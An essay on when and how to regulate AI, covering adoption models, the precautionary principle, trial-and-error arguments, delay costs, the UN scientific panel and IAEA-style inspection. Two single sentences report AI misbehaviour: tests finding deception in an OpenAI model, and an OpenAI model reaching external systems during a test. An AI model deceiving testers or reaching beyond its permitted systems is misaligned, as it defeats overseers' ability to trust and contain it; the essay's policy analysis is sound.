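Private firms will usually adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct this, but a regulator would need detailed information to set it. A single tax rate for the whole economy can slow adoption but cannot change the order. The regulator could instead keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and let firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

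These results support slow deployment more than slow research, because the new technology in the model improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it. The model also has a single planner, so no rival gains when the planner waits. It covers only growth below the discount rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that its way of trading output against damage may not suit extinction. Under some other assumptions, such as that regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the better course.

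The model's conclusions also depend heavily on its assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024) instead examines what changes when people learn about harms by using AI.

### The precautionary principle

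Governments that act before harm is proved can draw on a legal tradition, the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a fairly weak version, under which states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

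*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argued that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps until someone proves them safe forbids every option. For example, a regulator might refuse to approve an AI model that designs drugs because nobody has proved that it cannot help to make poisons. But nobody has proved that refusal is safe either, since some patients may die waiting for the drugs, so the principle forbids refusal too.

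Sunstein thinks many people find the principle useful because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the harm a new technology might do stands out more than the good it might do. They also tend to trust nature, fear the dangers that come easily to mind, ignore probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation. With AI these tendencies can also lead to too little caution. An AI catastrophe doesn't come easily to mind because nobody remembers one, and Bostrom suspected that people take existential risks too lightly because they have never witnessed such a disaster.

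Defenders of precaution can reply that the objection does not apply to the weak version. A government that follows the Rio wording still has to compare costs, but it cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Sunstein accepts much of this, agreeing that regulators should not have to be certain of harm before they act and that even a low risk may justify action, just as people buy smoke alarms for fires they do not expect.

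Another reply is to limit the principle to the worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against catastrophic outcomes on three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And some dangers involve uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

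Faced with uncertainty of that kind about existential risks, Bostrom prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. He rejects the tempting alternative, maximin, which is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some chance of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so every option has the same worst case, and people following maximin would enjoy themselves as if extinction were imminent.

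Limiting the principle to irreversible harm also requires defining "irreversible". Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. More usefully, he says the word can mean a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, or the loss of something irreplaceable. An AI accident and a delay in AI can both cause irreplaceable losses, such as deaths, so the loss of flexibility is the better guide for a regulator.

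Even a principle limited to catastrophes is hard to apply when both acting and not acting could lead to one. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains two examples. It defends pre-emptive force, as a last resort, against a country that insists on developing a technology likely to destroy humanity, but such an attack could start a catastrophic war. It also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, and favours developing superintelligence early because it could help reduce other dangers.

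Bostrom (2026) goes further in that direction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only the interests of people now alive, all of whom will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 years if it goes well. Counting expected years alone, that person gains from going ahead if the risk of immediate death is below 90%. In models that adjust for the quality of those years, for people valuing the near future more, and for progress in safety, Bostrom still finds that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

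The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. In 2002 Bostrom argued that an existential disaster is far more harmful if future generations matter. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he did not address what timing would minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect the best overall choice. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes as one of the people now alive, aged 58 and afraid that AI may kill him before he is 65.

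Even so, according to the 2026 paper's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy in many cases is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would be a precaution taken without proof of harm, and it would require someone able to stop.

That ability takes time to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments that wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable before building capacity will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Trained evaluators, access to company data and a tested way to halt a deployment cost little compared with a ban, and a government can leave them unused if the danger proves small. Sunstein's objection is much weaker against these preparations than against a rule that forbids a model until its developer proves it safe.

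## The case for learning by trial and error

Governments that act early may prepare for the wrong danger. Some critics of early regulation argue that people learn which dangers are real, and how to deal with them, mostly by using a technology. They think rules written beforehand tend to block benefits and miss many of the harms. The best-known version of this argument comes from disputes over nuclear power and chemicals in the 1970s and 1980s.

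### Wildavsky on resilience

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), defending his earlier claim that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk of all. He objected to the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error, a test the steam engine would have failed. He argued that the first models of a technology are rarely reliable and improve because people use them and fix what goes wrong.

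Wildavsky turned this into a theory in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. The book contrasts anticipation, predicting and preventing particular harms, with resilience, the capacity to absorb a harm, recover from it and correct its cause. Short's 1990 review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, identifies three principles behind the theory. The first is that nobody can be certain of an action's effects in advance. The second is that the same things cause both harm and safety, as when exercise strains the heart today but protects it in the long run. The third, the "rule of sacrifice", is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail.

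Wildavsky concluded that regulators should ask whether a technology does more good than harm, rather than whether it does any harm. He preferred resilience unless people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy will help without making things worse. Resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and communications. For instance, a stockpile of one vaccine protects against one virus, while good laboratories and spare hospital beds help in many emergencies that nobody foresaw.

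The rule of sacrifice is the hardest of these principles to apply to AI. It requires the rest of a system to keep working when one part fails, and backups help only if they do not fail for the same reason. But a few companies build the leading models, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so a single flaw could affect thousands of hospitals and banks at once. Wildavsky's remedy for shared weaknesses was variety. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. His theory may therefore support limiting how much a society depends on one AI model.

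Wildavsky also accepted that some errors are too serious to learn from. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's theory therefore conflicts with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments only if AI is not such a case.

Wildavsky's reading of history is open to question too. He reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered, and that public health improved partly because governments actively monitored it. Short also doubted that companies correct their errors when doing so hurts them in the short term.

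Learning from errors can also take too long. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, note that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. They studied how the United States had handled five technological risks and expected to find that regulators had done badly. Instead they found the elements of a sensible method for learning from errors while trying to keep them small, though regulators often applied it incompletely. The method included limiting the damage an error could do, starting cautiously, and testing for harm rather than waiting for accidents to reveal it.

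### Collingridge on keeping technology correctable

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can prevent a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. When the pollution later became obvious, whole societies depended on cars.

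The evidence dilemma in AI policy is a recent form of this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, so general-purpose AI may be an especially difficult case.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that stay correctable, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his advice meant keeping several options open, preferring small units with low fixed costs, and avoiding large projects that take a long time to build and need specialised infrastructure.

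Frontier AI has many of the features Collingridge distrusted, including huge data centres and few suppliers. Competition makes this worse, since companies racing to improve one design may stop exploring others. Some choices would still make AI easier to correct. A developer can sell access to a model rather than publish its weights, and a hospital that uses AI to read scans can keep enough radiologists to manage without it.

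These choices cost money, and Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend without the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. The earlier example of a technology with a 10% probability of being harmful shows the difficulty. Early use was worth 5 if permanent and 18.5 if a planner could withdraw the technology at a cost of 5, so the ability to withdraw it was worth 13.5. If the probability of harm is 1%, that ability is worth 1.35. A planner who cannot tell whether the probability is 1% or 10% does not know whether to pay 10 for the ability to withdraw.

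Croy's own, more modest proposal is that developers should keep at least some correctable options among the technologies they pursue. This needs less foresight, but it helps only if people can still switch to a correctable option when the main one fails.

### When only use reveals the harm

In the earlier two-period example, waiting was worth 9, more than permanent use, because everyone learned after the first period whether the technology was harmful, even if nobody had used it.

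Now suppose that people can learn this only by using the technology. A planner who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Using the technology in the second period would earn 10 but carry a 10% chance of losing 150, which is worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average. The planner would not use it, so waiting is worth 0. Using it now is still worth 5, even with no way to withdraw. The irreversibility effect therefore gives no reason to wait if the planner learns nothing by waiting.

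The example favours early use because the first period is always safe. If a harmful technology instead causes a loss of 150 in every period of use, permanent use is worth −10, and the planner should not start. But if the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period at a loss of 5, early use is worth −5 + 9 − 0.5 = 3.5. The planner accepts an expected loss at first to find out whether the technology is safe to keep.

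Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, develops this idea with a model in which a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, a larger amount of damage. The planner starts with an estimate of the probability that AI is harmful. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so adoption by a fifth of the economy gives a 20% chance. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

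When the planner can reverse adoption at no cost, the best choice is all or nothing. Full adoption is best if:

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b > 0

Here δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the gain from continuing if AI proves harmless. With b = 10, d = 150 and no discounting (δ = 1), full adoption is best when the probability of harm is below 12.5%. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would refuse to adopt AI if that probability were above about 6.7%.

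If adoption is permanent, the same figures lead to more caution. At a 5% probability of harm, the planner should start with about 68% of the economy rather than all of it. At 7%, the best share is about 47%, although a planner with no chance to learn would adopt nothing. Above about 8%, it is best not to start. Gans compares learning by use with learning in a laboratory, which does not depend on adoption:

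| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. Optimists are planners who, before they learn anything, expect the benefits to exceed the harms.

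The case for learning by use is stronger for AI's social effects than for dangerous behaviour that tests can reveal. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines but less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A short trial in schools might show that chatbots make assessment harder and discourage pupils, but miss the later benefits of personalised teaching. Developers can discover other problems before release, as OpenAI did when its tests found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

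The case for learning by trial and error is weakest for catastrophes. Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and in the model the damage is proportional to adoption and stops when the planner withdraws AI. If the loss is 1,500 instead of 150, full adoption is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below about 1.3%. And if the harm leaves nobody able to withdraw AI, society cannot act on what it has learned.

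In the model, small trials also reveal little, because the chance of discovering harm rises only in proportion to use. In practice, a trial in 50 hospitals might reveal most of what a national rollout would, and expose far fewer patients. Gans later recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in development, while it is still possible to limit the damage, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

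### AI as normal technology

Small trials help only if AI use does not spread faster than people can learn from them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to learn, because they think AI will spread much more slowly than it improves. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet rather than as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

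Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it widely. A new model has large effects only after companies build products on it and organisations change how they work. This takes longest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand proof. People can use that time to find and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prioritise resilience over trying to stop powerful models from spreading. They also worry that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

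Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position while announcing a new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of AI's effects to be limited by how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI chief executives ignore these bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep society safe. Others, they say, understand the bottlenecks but use them to protect existing institutions, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that they can spread AI's benefits and manage its risks.

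The 2026 piece also takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. It describes plans for regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that AI is already accelerating AI development, because agents can speed up coding, where success is easy to check, even if they are poor at choosing research questions.

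Slow adoption is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on it. Companies use new models internally before selling them, and the OpenAI model that reached external systems in August did so during a test. Criminals can adopt a new hacking tool without waiting for a regulator or retraining a workforce. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that alignment is only one of the many defences society needs, and that resilience is the most neglected. But organisational bottlenecks slow defenders too, so a hospital may need years to replace insecure software that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon.

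### Evidence-based policy

Bommasani and Narayanan also helped write *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*. It argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

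Earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, though they agree that evidence is essential. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and companies control much of the information about their own systems. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper proposes 15 regulatory goals for producing information about AI risks, including model registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

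The two papers agree on much of what governments should do first. They differ more over how much to worry about a high standard of proof, which matters most when a government is considering a restriction, such as blocking a release, with incomplete evidence. Nobody can provide past cases of a harm that has never happened, and the tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse demands for evidence. But some of those demands are still reasonable, because a rule based on a weak guess may do harm and be hard to remove.

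One way to narrow the dispute is to require stronger evidence for rules that would do more harm if they proved mistaken. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, so a plausible concern may justify it. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence. A temporary ban on a model that might do irreversible harm would still be a matter of judgement, because either imposing it wrongly or wrongly failing to impose it could be serious.

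### What delay costs

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm a year's delay in frontier AI would do, but a rough calculation illustrates the possible scale. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If AI eventually leads to treatments that prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting them a year later would mean about a million more deaths.

Delay would also reduce growth. World output is more than $110 trillion a year. If AI would raise annual growth by one percentage point, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in each later year, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year. Lower incomes can also harm health. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old manufacturing worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

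Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage research. Gans cites a finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability law might be extended.

The harm from a delay depends on what is delayed. Hospitals and laboratories could still use existing models during a pause in training new ones. If clinical trials are the main bottleneck in medicine, the pause may delay new treatments by less than its full length. Kapoor and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make drug testing faster and more efficient, which could save lives however fast AI advances.

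Delay may also be justified even if people die whom AI would have saved. Suppose that a year's delay leads to a million such deaths but lowers the risk of an AI disaster that kills everyone. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.012 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent almost all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay must lower the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Both figures include only people now alive and treat all deaths equally, whereas Bostrom's surgery comparison counts years of life, which can favour speed.

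Supporters of delay still have to show that the extra time would go into better safeguards rather than let a less careful developer take the lead.

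## Proposal: a shared scientific assessment

Governments that disagree about when to act on AI often start from different estimates of the danger. One proposal would address this by having an international group of scientists set out what researchers know and where they disagree before anyone negotiates rules. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, argued in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand".

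Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Without a shared assessment, they have to rely on the developers or on the few governments that can run their own tests. Rival governments also have little reason to trust each other's findings, but may find it easier to accept those of a body that includes scientists from both sides. Common evidence could narrow many of the disputes over forecasts and causal models that *Why They Disagree* identified. Governments can also take part without accepting inspectors or limits on their companies.

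### How the climate panel works

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. It publishes a full assessment of the existing literature every six or seven years and does no research of its own.

Governments agree the outline of each report and, along with observer organisations, nominate experts. Governments also elect a bureau of scientists, which chooses the authors from these nominees and aims for a balance of expertise, region and gender. The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to both experts and governments, and must respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors responded to about 78,000 comments.

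Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. In 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income from one summary, but the charts stayed in the full report. Governments can therefore influence what the most widely read pages leave out, but would find it much harder to insert a false claim.

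This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later, because its own delegates approved the text. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings policymakers cannot use. The procedure takes years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

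### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned a faster assessment. An interim edition, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both.

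Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The advisers gave technical feedback, but the independent writing team decided what to include. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed drafts. China was among the countries that nominated an adviser, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

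The contributors included people on both sides of the argument about acting early. The writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani, who expect organisations to limit the speed of AI's effects, and Casper, who has warned against setting the standard of proof too high. Narayanan and Acemoglu were senior advisers. The contributors' joint work suggests that people who disagree about policy can still agree on a description of the evidence. The support for this is modest, because the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor.

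The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities were improving quickly but unevenly. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, yet leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their attacks. Tests before release did not reliably predict how useful or risky a model would be in practice. The report also favoured layered safeguards.

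They also acknowledged that they did not know whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, or how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still prevent people from making biological weapons. Economists disagreed about future job losses. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, though demand for junior workers was falling in some occupations exposed to AI. Progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Much of the evidence about dangers that only future systems would pose came from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

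### The UN panel

The UN's panel has a wider remit. The General Assembly created it and an accompanying Global Dialogue in August 2025, through a resolution adopted without a vote (UN General Assembly, 2025). The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them on the Secretary-General's recommendation after an open call. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates have to disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the members elected Bengio and Ressa. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites, so agreement between the panel and the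 report is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. These are among the subjects on which rival governments most need reliable information about each other.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The findings cover seven domains:

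- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel's broad scope brings in harms that a study of frontier risks could easily miss. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. From comparing evidence across countries, the panel infers that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

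It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It could not determine whether AI's productivity gains on particular tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

### What Geneva produced

The panel has to present each annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all governments as well as companies, researchers and civil society. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, though other accounts give higher figures.

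The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs rather than binding commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. AI could do much good if people weigh its opportunities against its risks. Poorer countries need investment and skills as well as access. Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these points, but they would not help a regulator decide whether to block a model.

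The main states wanted different things from the process. In February the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and the European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, wanted a fair part in shaping the rules.

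*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Geneva a White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In the 1,500 written submissions that preceded the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So for many governments, the urgent problem is being left behind. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives governments another place to pursue that concern.

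The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors, because they must also hold negotiations to agree "common understandings on priority areas". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that views still differ even on the scope of AI governance. The results will inform a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

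The three assessments give governments quite different roles:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them | Nominate advisers | Appoint members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides the final text | Authors write the report; governments approve the summary line by line | The writing team | The panel |
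| Time between full assessments | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |

### Can an annual report keep up?

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of between 3 and 8. On the IPCC's six-year cycle, a figure could be six years old and too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The 2026 International AI Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date. In February the report treated a dramatic acceleration as one possibility among several, but by the autumn Amodei was describing one that had already begun.

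Defenders of the model answer that scientists can publish shorter pieces between annual reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that working groups report twice a year, with extra reports on urgent topics, and release everything first as a draft. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025, and the UN panel has started issuing thematic briefs. But Oweke points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The subjects the panel named in July, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, also don't include the frontier capabilities that change fastest.

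A yearly report can document findings that stay current longer than test scores do. Companies' control over how outsiders evaluate their models, for example, is unlikely to disappear within a few months. But a regulator who has six weeks to decide on a release needs fresh test results for that model, and the UN panel cannot supply them because its mandate is to review existing research. Governments would still need their own testing institutes, or access to someone else's.

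### Does political balance weaken the science?

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* for leaving its relations with states and industry unclear. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions, and it had published no declarations of interest for individual members. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian nominee's links to state institutions.

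Tucker and colleagues stress that missing disclosures are not evidence of capture. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and states do not approve the text line by line. Excluding everyone from industry would also deprive the panel of people who know how companies build these systems. Regional balance can improve the science too, since a panel of American and British researchers might never have looked at medical translation into Tigrinya.

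The criticism about disagreement is harder to answer. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disputes, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. A minister deciding how much to spend on defences against engineered pandemics would want to know whether one expert dissented or fifteen. The panel could fix this without giving up its political balance, by publishing minority views and stating its confidence in each finding, as the IPCC does.

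Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers' self-assessment but then relies on evidence from developers. The panel has few alternatives for now, but it could still say which findings depend on developers' data.

### Does agreed evidence lead to action?

Scientific assessment has a mixed record on climate change. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later, and later reports informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990. Scientific assessments of the ozone layer accompanied much more effective action.

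Some early signs suggest that lawmakers use the AI assessments. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July at which participants said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. Participants also said that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm appears in Chinese AI law. The speakers were anonymous, and borrowing categories is a modest form of influence, but common categories would help the United States and China compare incidents.

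Agreement about the danger does not remove the incentive to race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams can cut corners even when they know exactly how this raises the risk of disaster. The US objection to the UN panel was about who should govern AI, and better evidence would not answer it. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This may keep more governments involved, but it leaves them to decide how much risk to accept and which limits to place on their own developers.

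## Proposal: common rules with international inspection

A government that limits its own developers will want to know whether other governments do the same. Some researchers therefore propose an international body that would set common safety rules and check that countries follow them.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out the tasks that international bodies could take on. The group, which included Bengio and Dafoe, listed eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The group then described four model institutions:

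| Institution | Main functions | Existing bodies it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |
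| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research with shared compute and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

The UN's scientific panel already does much of the commission's work, but nobody yet sets and enforces worldwide safety rules for frontier models. Ho and colleagues say a governance organisation could harmonise national rules, which would spare small countries from writing their own and make it easier for companies to sell abroad. It could also monitor compliance, which becomes necessary when states could gain by undercutting one another.

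Monitoring varies in how intrusive it is. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. Aviation and shipping bodies check whether a country has adopted suitable laws, and sometimes whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option for AI would be to send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

### How nuclear inspectors check a state

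The usual model for heavy monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. By June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. In 2024, its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

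The IAEA's overview of safeguards and UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describe the process:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and supplies the design of each facility, starting when it decides to build one.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of its material, and the state reports them to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the facility's records and their own measurements. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-proof seals.
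3. Routine inspections, some of them unannounced, cover agreed points through which material should flow. If these inspections and the state's explanations are not enough, the agency can request a special inspection.
4. When something does not match, the state first gets a chance to explain. A discrepancy that involves enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, goes to the agency's Director General.
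5. The Director General reports serious cases to the Board of Governors, which represents member states. The Board can demand a correction, suspend technical help and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

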